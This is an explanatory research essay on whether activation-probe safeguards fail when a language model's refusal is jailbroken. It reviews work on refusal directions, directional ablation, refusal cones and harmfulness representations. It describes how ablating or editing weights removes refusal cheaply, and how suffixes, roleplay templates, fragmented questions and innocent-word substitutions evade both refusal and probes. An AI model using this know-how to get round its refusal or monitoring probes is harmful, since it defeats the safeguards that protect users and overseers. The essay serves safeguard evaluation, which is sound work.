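# Do activation probes fail when a language model's refusal fails?

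## What would it mean for a probe and refusal to fail together?

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta train the large language models behind their chat assistants to help with most requests and refuse harmful ones, but people keep finding ways around refusal. Some developers therefore add a second safeguard called an activation probe. This is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a conversation, and flags the conversation when those numbers resemble the ones that harmful requests produce. The obvious weakness is that the probe's input comes from the same model whose refusal the attacker has just bypassed.

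### What the model computes, and where refusal comes from

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small neural network, which works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives this account, but it is best known for finding a "refusal direction" that, when removed from the activations,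 stops a model from refusing.

A token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the first activation that can reflect the whole request is the one at the request's last token. The chat template puts a few fixed marker tokens between the request and the reply, and the model computes the reply's first token from the activation at the last marker. As Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, whatever determines whether the reply opens with a refusal must therefore be readable from that activation.

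A language model first learns only to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations, or reward the replies they prefer, until it reliably responds to harmful requests with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". This works well on plainly worded requests. Arditi and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to each of 13 chat models, and the models refused nearly all of them.

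A jailbreak is a prompt changed so that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of change: appending a string of odd-looking tokens found by a search algorithm, rewording the request to use persuasion, and placing the request in a ready-made template. Roleplay templates are a familiar example of the third kind, and the harmful request can still be stated openly within the story.

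### How a probe turns an activation into an alarm

The simplest probe is linear. It takes an activation x and computes

score = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a constant. The dot means multiply entry by entry and add up. If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the exchange. Take an invented activation with three entries, x = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, −1, 2) and b = −3. The score is 2 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 1, and with a threshold of 0 the probe flags it. Suppose now that the attacker wraps the same request in a story and the activation moves to (1, 1, 0.5). The score falls to −2 and no alarm sounds. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space and the score measures how far along it the activation lies, so a wrapper that pushes the activation backwards along w beats the probe.

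Developers find w and b by training on labelled examples. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. Developers choose the threshold separately. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

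The alternative to a probe is a text classifier, a separate model that classifies the text of the prompt or reply without using the protected model's activations. Running one takes far more computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe needs fewer because the protected model has already computed the activations, and the probe only has to multiply them by its weights.

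Developers choose probes in particular because probes take little compute to run. They wouldn't need a safeguard behind refusal if training a model to reject harmful queries worked reliably, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training techniques are not robust enough.

### Joint failure and the conditional miss rate

Safeguards are usually layered because one may catch what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) traces the condition for this to older research on combining classifiers. A second detector helps to the extent that it fails on different inputs from the first. If it misses the prompts that the first lets through, it adds little protection, however well it performs on others.

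Call a harmful prompt a joint failure when the model does not refuse it and the probe does not flag it. The share of harmful prompts that end this way is

P(joint failure) = P(refusal fails) × P(probe misses, given that refusal failed).

The second factor is the conditional miss rate, which is the share of prompts the probe misses among the harmful prompts that got past refusal. Anyone relying on the probe as a backstop needs to know this rate, and it can't be calculated from the probe's overall accuracy.

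Suppose that 100 of 1,000 harmful attempts get past refusal, and that the probe misses 50 of the 1,000, or 5%. If the probe's misses were independent of refusal failures, it would also miss about 5% of the 100, so about 5 attempts would get past both layers. If 40 of the 50 misses were among those 100 attempts, 40 would get past both, eight times as many.

| Invented example, 1,000 harmful attempts | Independent failures | Clustered failures |
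|---|---|---|
| Past refusal, probe flags | 95 | 60 |
| Past refusal, probe misses (joint failure) | 5 | 40 |
| Refused, probe flags | 855 | 890 |
| Refused, probe misses | 45 | 10 |
| Overall miss rate | 5% | 5% |
| Conditional miss rate | 5% | 40% |

A developer who tests the probe alone on these 1,000 prompts sees 95% detection in both columns. The clustered probe does stop 60 of the 100 attempts that refusal let through, but much of its 95% detection rate comes from flagging 890 prompts that the model refused anyway.

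Alotaibi and Ahmed write the same relation with a correlation. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two layers fail, and ρ is the correlation between their failures on the same prompts, the joint failure rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When ρ is zero, the probability of joint failure is p₁p₂, which is the independence assumption. In the clustered column, ρ is about 0.54, which is well short of perfect correlation but enough to multiply the joint failures by eight.

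Their experiments produced something like the clustered column. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an older open model from Meta that refuses readily, a probe on a middle layer blocked 514 of 800 adversarial prompts, or 64%. Yet the pattern of which prompts succeeded hardly changed when the probe was added, and had a correlation of 0.965 with the pattern for the same model without any safeguard. Most of the prompts the probe blocked would have failed anyway. This was one run on one small model, so the figure shouldn't be generalized, but it shows that a probe can block most adversarial prompts while adding very little protection.

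To measure a conditional miss rate, researchers have to test both layers on the same prompt. If an attacker tunes one prompt to get past refusal and another to get past the probe, success with both on the same topic does not show whether any single prompt passes both. The label "got past refusal" can also be unreliable, because researchers often detect refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. Mishra and colleagues found that this method counts many replies as answers when they hedge, sanitise the content or decline in other words. A probe that flags the prompts behind those replies is then credited with catching refusal failures that were not really failures.

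### Why both layers might miss the same prompt

A high conditional miss rate has at least three possible causes, and a developer's response should depend on the cause.

The probe may be reading the refusal. Mishra and colleagues treat a probe's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise.

The judgment combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the act it asks for. The plan is the model's propensity to refuse. A developer who trains a probe on ordinary prompts cannot easily tell which one it has learned to track, because a well-trained model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the rest. If the probe mostly tracks the plan, any framing that makes refusal less likely also lowers the probe's score. Such a probe can still detect harmful requests better than the model's visible refusals do, because it registers near-refusals that don't show in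 the final reply, but it cannot catch a request the model is fully willing to answer.

A different probe can fix this if the activations contain another usable signal. The developer might read the activations at another token, or add training examples in which the model answered a harmful request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) gives some reason for hope. It compared harmful requests with matched harmless requests on the same topics. In successful attacks, the average difference in activations between the two stayed strong at the request's tokens but weakened at the markers just before the reply. However, a difference between group averages does not guarantee that a probe can classify individual prompts.

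A probe and refusal may also fail together because the model never recognises the harm, meaning that its activations for the prompt don't differ from those for harmless prompts in any way that tracks harm. An attacker can scatter a dangerous question through a codebase in fragments, or replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. If the model processes the result as a coding exercise or a riddle, refusal has no harm signal to act on, and no choice of weights will let a probe find one in the same activations. A text classifier might help, because it is a different model with different training. Waiting for the reply might also help, since Cunningham and colleagues found that scattered fragments often become detectable once the model starts its reply and puts them back together. But a model can also decode such a prompt well enough to answer it without registering the content as harmful,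 so a competent answer doesn't prove that the harm signal is there.

Finally, the prompt may be hard for any detector. Kramár and colleagues work on cyberattacks, where harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems. Two safeguards that share no components could both fail on such prompts, so difficulty alone can produce correlated failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure how much it contributes. They separately attacked seven safeguards, two of them probes, around Vicuna-7B, a weakly protected open model. When they excluded pairs involving a text classifier that blocked almost everything, 71% of the association between safeguards disappeared once they accounted for how easily the bare model could be made to comply with each harmful request. On Llama-2 the share was only 34%. A raw correlation between refusal and probe failures is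 therefore not enough to show that the shared activations cause them.

Running a text classifier on the same prompts helps separate these explanations. If a second probe on the same model catches what the original probe missed, the original probe was at fault. If every probe fails but the text classifier succeeds, the protected model probably lacks the signal. If the text classifier fails too, the prompt is probably hard. The test is rough, since a text classifier can succeed merely because its developers had better training data, and a real batch of misses will include all three causes.

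### Two reasonable expectations

Even before looking at any results, there is a decent case that a probe and refusal will fail together, because both depend on the model's activations. A jailbreak works by changing what the model computes, and the probe reads only those computations. The two safeguards may even depend on the same signal. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work often assumed the refusal direction to be the model's representation of harm. If it is, suppressing refusal would also remove the signal that the probe uses to detect harm. Cunningham and colleagues, who favour probes, concede that probes might be weaker than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model being attacked. Jailbreak templates do change probe scores. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained probes to read the final token of plain prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B,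 the probe caught 95.0% of plain harmful requests but 72.2% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates.

The opposite expectation is that a probe reading the model's representation of harm could still work when refusal fails, because recognising harm is different from acting on it. Chat models are trained both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a jailbreak may shift the balance towards following instructions without changing how the model represents the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls internal probes "harder to fool" because an attacker who can trick the final output will find the internal representations much harder to manipulate. In the closest test of that claim, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's errors were more independent of a text classifier's errors than two text classifiers' errors were of each other. That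 is a good reason to pair a probe with a text classifier, but it doesn't show whether the probe's errors are independent of refusal's.

The two views imply different conditional miss rates. If shared activations fully explain why probes and refusal fail together, the rate should be well above the overall miss rate for any probe trained on that model. If a model can represent the harm and comply anyway, the rate should vary widely between probes. A probe that has learned to predict refusals would still fail when refusal does, even if the model's activations clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

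## What controls refusal inside a model, and what would losing it do to a probe?

A jailbreak has to change the model's activations to defeat refusal, but this harms a probe only if the probe's score depends on what changed. In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues could largely switch refusal off by removing a single direction from the activations, and switch it on by adding that direction. This makes it easier to predict how much a probe shares with refusal than if refusal depended on thousands of scattered quantities.

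### How to find a refusal direction

They started with 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for phishing ideas, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday tasks. They ran each model on both sets and recorded its activations at the post-instruction tokens, the template's markers between request and reply. Then, for each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted one average from the other:

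r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

This method is called difference-in-means. The vector r points from the mean harmless activation to the mean harmful one, and its length is the distance between them. Scaling r to length one gives r̂, which keeps only the direction.

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, so it yields 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They kept a vector only if adding it tipped the model towards refusing harmless prompts and removing it barely changed the model's predictions on those prompts. Of those, they chose the vector whose removal reduced refusal most. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because many refusals begin with the word "I" and a direction close to the output might do little more than make that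 word likely. Removing such a direction would block the usual wording of a refusal without affecting its cause.

In nine of the 13 models, the selected vector came from the last marker before the reply. In both Llama-3 models, it came from the marker right after the request.

To remove the direction, Arditi and colleagues used directional ablation, which replaces each activation x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x).

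The product r̂·x measures how far x extends along r̂. Multiplying it by r̂ gives the part of x along that direction, which the subtraction removes. For example, if x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), then x′ = (0, 4). The researchers applied this at every layer and every token, so that the model could not represent the direction anywhere. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now answered many of them. Llama-3-8B, for instance, wrote a defamatory article about a president's supposed heroin habit, which it had previously refused to do.

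For the opposite test, they added r at every token in the layer it came from and gave the models 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation did little other damage. Llama-3-70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 79.9% before ablation, and most other models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics were similarly stable. However, every model did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers therefore can't assume that disabling refusal will also make a model useless to an attacker.

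Anyone with a model's weights can make the change permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it never writes along r̂. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs under $5 of computation for a 70-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to 79.2% of requests. The edited Llama-2 7B did so for 79.9% without its default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe, and for 22.6% with it. So at least in Llama-2, something besides this direction can still prevent harmful answers.

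### The direction could also mean "harm"

The name "refusal direction" describes what happens when researchers intervene on the direction. Arditi and colleagues caution that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or might have no simple meaning.

Their prompts can't settle this, because harm and refusal went together in nearly all of them, and Arditi and colleagues filtered exceptions out of their validation and test sets. The subtraction therefore picks up both. The interventions can't settle it either, because a model would stop refusing whether it no longer detected danger or still detected it but no longer refused in response. The yoga reply is weak evidence for the "danger" reading, because a model pushed into refusing has to give some reason, and danger is the reason it gives most often.

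A probe would lose its signal along with refusal if the refusal direction represents danger. If the direction instead represents the decision to refuse, a harm signal may survive elsewhere in the activations. Zhao and colleagues argue that one does, at the last token of the request.

### What an adversarial suffix did to the direction

Ablation requires access to the model's internals, which most attackers don't have, so Arditi and colleagues checked whether a text jailbreak has a similar effect. They found one adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking tokens, that reliably got past refusal in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions that this model refuses and ran each one three times: alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length, to test whether any junk string would work.

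At the last token before the reply, activations for harmful instructions pointed strongly along the refusal direction, both with no suffix and with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, this alignment fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. Each layer's attention step has several heads, each of which draws on its own selection of earlier tokens. The researchers examined the eight heads whose output contributed most to the refusal direction. On a plain harmful prompt, these heads attended mainly to the request. When the adversarial suffix followed the request, their attention shifted to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply.

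A probe that scored activations along r̂ at that last token would rate these successful attacks about as low as harmless requests. The probe and the refusal would then fail together, though the evidence is one suffix on one very small model. Arditi and colleagues also chose the eight heads because they contribute to the refusal direction, so other heads may have kept attending to the request. They note that Zou and colleagues (2023) had found a representation of harmfulness that adversarial suffixes hardly changed. The two results needn't conflict if the groups were measuring different signals.

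### How much of its score a probe loses

For a linear probe it is easy to work out what ablation costs. Let the weights w have length one, and count the constant b as part of the threshold. The score after ablation is

w·x′ = w·x − (w·r̂)(r̂·x).

The score therefore falls by (w·r̂)(r̂·x). Because w and r̂ have length one, w·r̂ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the probe reads exactly the refusal direction and 0 if the two are at right angles. The second factor, r̂·x, is how strongly the prompt originally expressed the refusal direction.

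Suppose a prompt scores 10 on a probe with a threshold of 5, and r̂·x = 8. If the cosine is 0.9, the score falls by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, to 2.8, and the probe misses the prompt. If the cosine is 0.1, the score falls by only 0.8, to 9.2, and the probe still catches it. The probe starts to miss this prompt when the cosine rises above 5/8, or 0.625. A probe can therefore overlap considerably with the refusal direction and still catch a prompt that started well above the threshold. With the same r̂·x, a prompt that started at 5.5 would be missed at any cosine above about 0.06.

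A linear probe that is accurate and loses little under ablation generally has to read a different layer or token from the one r came from, where harmful and harmless prompts differ in some way that r doesn't capture. At the layer and token r came from, the average harmful activation differs from the average harmless one by exactly r, so deleting the component along r̂ makes the two averages equal. No linear probe reading there can then give harmful prompts a higher average score than harmless ones. If the low-cosine probe in the example read that layer and token, and harmless prompts had a component of about zero along r̂, the 0.8 points would be the whole average gap between the groups, and a threshold of 5 would flag most harmless prompts as well.

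### Where the formula stops working

In practice, ablation edits the activations at every layer, while the formula includes only a single edit to the activation that the probe reads. Each layer computes its output from activations that earlier edits have already changed. A probe at layer 20 reads the result of 19 altered layers, so it can lose part of its signal even if w is exactly perpendicular to r̂.

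Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for a second direction that controls refusal and is at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the other appeared at each layer, using 128 harmful instructions. By the later layers, removing either direction had weakened the other, although the formula predicts no loss when the cosine is zero, as it is for directions at right angles.

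They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' alignment with the other at any layer examined. This would be a better standard for a probe than a low cosine because it also counts the indirect effects, but testing it requires running the ablated model, while computing a cosine takes only the two vectors.

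A text jailbreak also departs from the formula because it changes the input and deletes nothing. In the Qwen experiment, the suffix lowered the refusal component to about the harmless level, which need not be zero. More importantly, the new tokens can also change the activation in directions unrelated to refusal. If the jailbreak changes the activation by Δx, the score changes by w·Δx, and the change along r̂ is only one contribution. The probe with a cosine of 0.1 loses 0.8 points if the jailbreak removes the refusal component. If the added story or suffix lowers the score by another 6 points through other directions, the score ends at 3.2 and the probe misses the prompt. Changes in those other directions could also raise the score, for instance if the probe learned in training to associate strange suffixes with harm.

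A low cosine with the refusal direction is therefore a reason to expect a probe to keep working when refusal fails, but it can't replace a test on jailbroken prompts. A high cosine is more informative, because suppressing that direction then removes most of the probe's score unless other changes make up for it.

### Refusal has more than one direction

So far we have compared a probe with only one refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and left better ways of extracting directions to others, so it doesn't rule out other directions that work just as well. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

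Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction by averaging activations. Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until it met three requirements. Removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests, adding it had to make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it had to leave replies to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every mixture made by adding a set of vectors together in non-negative amounts, so a cone built from two vectors contains every direction between them. To find one, they started from several vectors at right angles to one another and adjusted them until their mixtures also met the requirements.

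They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They checked each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and ablating them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller models, so five is not a firm count of the dimensions. But even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions that control refusal.

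Some of these directions also passed the test of representational independence from the difference-in-means direction and from one another. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these independent directions together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more produced more than ablating the difference-in-means direction did. Ablating Arditi and colleagues' direction was therefore neither the only way to turn refusal off nor the most effective.

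An attacker can suppress at least one of these independent directions with text alone, without editing activations. Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of them. The suffixes greatly reduced it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. However, the search for these suffixes used the model's internals.

A developer can build a probe with a cosine of zero to the difference-in-means direction, and it can still fail if an attacker suppresses another direction in the cone. Suppose the probe has a cosine of 0.8 with that other direction, and the prompt from the earlier example has a component of 8 along it. Suppressing that direction lowers the score by 6.4 points to 3.6, and the probe misses the prompt.

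Small overlaps can also add up. If an attacker removes several directions b₁, b₂, … at right angles to one another, the score falls by

(w·b₁)(b₁·x) + (w·b₂)(b₂·x) + …

Suppose the probe has a cosine of 0.4 with each of five such directions, and a prompt that scores 10 has a component of 3 along each. Removing one direction lowers the score by 1.2 points to 8.8, and the probe still catches the prompt. Removing all five lowers it by 6 points to 4, and the probe misses the prompt, a failure that a developer would not find by testing the directions one at a time.

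The loss could be larger than this sum. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports that ablating more refusal directions moved the average harmful activation closer to the average harmless one and clustered the harmful prompts more tightly. That leaves any linear probe with less signal for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. However, the result comes from editing activations, and a text jailbreak may not be able to suppress so many directions at once.

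### One direction is enough, but it isn't the only one

In the newest test of this dispute, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) examined how many directions a researcher has to steer to control refusal. They used three methods to extract sets of one, two, three and five directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For harmful requests, one direction was enough both to suppress refusal and to induce it, and more directions added little. But different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. The results support both Arditi and colleagues' claim that a single direction can control refusal and Wollschläger and colleagues' claim that there are several such directions.

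The results were different when the refusal had nothing to do with harm. Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Removing directions taken from refusals of harmful requests did little to stop these refusals. Even removing five directions extracted from general refusals failed in Llama, and in Qwen removing that many made the replies incoherent. So "the refusal direction" is shorthand for a direction that controls refusals of harmful requests, which are the refusals a probe has to back up.

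Both models are small, and neither reasons at length before it replies. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) reports that the reasoning model Qwen 3 also has refusal subspaces with several dimensions, but calls for more work on how the subspaces found by different methods relate to each other.

### Different reasons to refuse

Models also refuse requests because they can't see an image, because the question is incomplete, or because the question assumes they have a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, crime, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

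The directions clearly differed by category. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, at 0.917, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were almost at right angles, at −0.062. Directions computed from different prompts in the same category had cosines of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

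Yet when Joad and colleagues added the directions to the activations, nearly all of them made the models refuse more harmful requests and also more harmless ones, with much the same trade-off between the two. The style of the refusal differed. In Gemma, the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced confused replies, and the one for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is an AI. The table gives the Gemma figures for four categories. Joad and colleagues chose the test prompts for addition so that the unmodified model refused half of each group.

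| Category behind the direction (Gemma-2-9B) | Cosine with general safety direction | Harmful requests refused after adding it | Harmless requests refused after adding it | Refusals undone by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Crime | 0.734 | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.234 | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.127 | 92% | 94% | 0.0% |

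These strengths were high enough to make the model refuse almost everything, so some of the similarity may arise only because refusal rates were near their maximum. Joad and colleagues have a second argument for a shared mechanism. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, and found that the categories share a core set of features, while each also has some of its own. The 11 directions would then be different mixtures of largely the same features.

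If a jailbreak works by suppressing the shared features, it lowers the score of every probe that gives those features positive weight. That includes a probe that reads the incomplete-request direction, even though its cosine with the safety direction is only 0.127, which makes it look almost independent of refusal.

However, a direction that can cause refusal when added isn't necessarily one that refusal needs. Removing the incomplete-request direction undid none of Gemma's refusals, so a jailbreak is unlikely to succeed by suppressing that direction alone. Whether a probe fails along with refusal depends on what the model loses when refusal fails, so the directions that matter are those whose removal stops refusal. The directions in Wollschläger and colleagues' cones meet this test, but most of Joad and colleagues' 11 category directions don't, at least in Gemma, so those 11 shouldn't be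 treated as equally threatening to a probe.

The removal results are also less stable than the rest. Removing the general safety direction undid only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, yet in another of Joad and colleagues' experiments, removing a safety-derived direction stopped Gemma refusing any of the hate speech and crime requests tested. According to the main results for Qwen-7B, removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 87.1% of refusals. In the appendix's detailed results, that figure belongs to a direction from a different set of prompts, and the mixed directions average 35.0%. Five versions of the mixed direction, each computed from a different random draw of 33 harmful prompts, ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%. A developer who measures a probe's overlap with the refusal direction is using one such estimate, and removing a direction computed from another 33 prompts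 might have undone a very different share of refusals.

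## Do models represent harmfulness separately from refusal?

To test this, researchers need harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao and colleagues collected both kinds for three open chat models, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and compared the models' activations at two tokens. They concluded that the models mainly encode harmfulness at one token and refusal at the other. If that is right, a developer can make a probe less dependent on refusal partly by choosing which token's activations it uses.

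### Two tokens that follow the whole request

One of the two is the last instruction token, which ends the user's request. The other is the last of the post-instruction tokens, the markers that follow the request. These markers are the same for every prompt, so they add no information about the request and only give the model more computation before it replies.

Zhao and colleagues first tested whether that extra computation matters for refusal. They gave the models plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set, with the markers and then without them. Without the markers, the reply began straight after the request.

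| Model | Refused with markers | Refused without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 98% | 81.3% |

Refusal fell in all three models, which suggests that part of the refusal signal forms only at the markers. But the models still refused more than half of the requests, so another part must form earlier. The markers may matter less than this drop suggests. Without them, the prompt is in a format the model wasn't trained on, and the model may just continue the text. When asked for a tutorial on manipulating people, Llama2 began with a chatty introduction to magic tricks. Zhao and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their method counts a reply like this as acceptance.

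### Where the exceptions fall

The main experiment asks which prompts have similar activations. At each token and layer, Zhao and colleagues computed two averages, one over harmful prompts that the model refused and one over harmless prompts that it accepted. They then scored the activation h of any other prompt by comparing it with both:

s = cos(h, average refused harmful) − cos(h, average accepted harmless).

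An activation with cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.1, so it is closer to the refused harmful prompts. An activation with a negative score is closer to the accepted harmless ones.

Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused can show whether activations group by harm or by refusal. Neither kind went into the averages. If activations group by harm, the accepted harmful requests should score above zero and the refused harmless ones below zero. If they group by refusal, the signs should be reversed.

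At the last instruction token, both kinds of exception mostly fell on the side that matched their harmfulness, in all three models and across layers. At the final marker, they fell on the side that matched the model's behaviour. This grouping appeared in early layers of Llama3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the two tokens before the end of the request and all the markers, but only the last instruction token separated both kinds of exception by harm in every model.

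These scores are group averages at single layers. To score individual prompts, Zhao and colleagues averaged s over all the layers, using different reference prompts at each token:

harmfulness belief = average over layers of [cos(h, average harmful) − cos(h, average harmless)], at the last instruction token

refusal belief = average over layers of [cos(h, average refused) − cos(h, average accepted)], at the final marker.

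What Zhao and colleagues call a "belief" is only a similarity score averaged across layers. For example, layer scores of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.05 would give a belief of about 0.08. On Llama2, the two beliefs rose and fell together for refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts. Refused harmless prompts had a clearly low harmfulness belief. Many accepted harmful prompts had a positive harmfulness belief, so their activations still resembled those of other harmful requests even though the model answered them. A probe built on this score would miss the other accepted harmful prompts, which had a negative harmfulness belief.

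The choice of prompts leaves some doubt about the clustering. The refused harmless prompts all came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them, such as how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. The harmless average also included XSTest prompts that the model accepted. The two groups could therefore end up together at the last instruction token just because they share a style. But a shared style can't explain why the refused prompts then moved to the other side at the final marker, so refusal does seem to dominate there.

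According to the appendix, Zhao and colleagues chose the accepted harmful prompts separately for the two tokens. For the last instruction token, they could use requests that the model answered only without the markers. The model would have refused some of these in normal use, so they aren't the failures that a probe has to catch. The belief scores are better evidence here because, by default, they define acceptance by how the model behaves with the normal template.

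### The harmfulness direction and its small overlap with refusal

Zhao and colleagues used difference-in-means to compute a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the final marker. In both cases, the model refused most of the harmful prompts and accepted the harmless ones, so the labels don't separate harm from refusal any better than Arditi and colleagues' did. Any difference between the two directions therefore comes from the choice of token.

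On Llama2, the average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1. For comparison, the activations of new requests had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it accepted. By the ablation formula, the score of a probe whose weights lie along the harmfulness direction would fall by only about a tenth of the refusal component that a jailbreak removes.

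However, a low cosine doesn't show that two directions represent different things. Wollschläger and colleagues found directions at right angles that all controlled refusal. Zhao and colleagues' cosine also compares activations from two different tokens, and a model might encode the same information along different directions at each token.

Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, didn't at first show whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. On Llama3, adding the harmfulness direction to the tokens of harmless requests at layer 9 made the model refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse all of them. These results would be expected if the harmfulness direction were a slightly worse estimate of the refusal direction. On Llama2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction induced far fewer refusals than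 the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal may sometimes not be enough to cause refusal, but the direction may also capture harm less well in those two models.

### An experiment in which harm and refusal predict opposite answers

Zhao and colleagues used what they called the reply inversion task to tell the two directions apart. In this task, more harm should lead to less refusal wording.

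The test puts a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, after the words "User wants to" and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." Without steering, the model should answer "No". A refusal might also begin with "No", and a helpful reply with "Certainly". Adding the direction should therefore change the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model represent the request as more harmful, but leave it at "No" if it only makes the model more likely to refuse.

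On Qwen2 the two directions had the effects that these readings predict.

| Request | Change to the activations | Correct answer | Answer after the change tends towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No | No |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | No | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
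| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly | Certainly |

This is much stronger evidence than a cosine of 0.1. If both directions only triggered refusal, adding either should have kept the answer at "No", however different their geometry. Adding one of them changed it to "Certainly", which a direction that only promotes refusal shouldn't do. The fourth row is further evidence, because subtracting a refusal signal shouldn't make "No" more likely.

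The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token, including the markers, where it can act directly on the first word of the answer. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they confined it to the request. That result also supports their conclusion, since the harmfulness direction did change the answer when added to the same tokens. They also took harmful-minus-harmless directions from several tokens and added each of them before the question. In both Qwen2 and Llama3, the direction from the last instruction token pushed the answer towards "Certainly" most strongly.

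The results cover Qwen2 and Llama3 but not Llama2, the model with the reported cosine of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues also had to adapt the wording of the question to each model, because the models sometimes answered the original request instead.

### What else the direction could be tracking

The inversion task shows that the direction influences the model's answers about harm, but not that it represents harm in general. A probe that relies on a narrower feature will fail when an attacker changes that feature.

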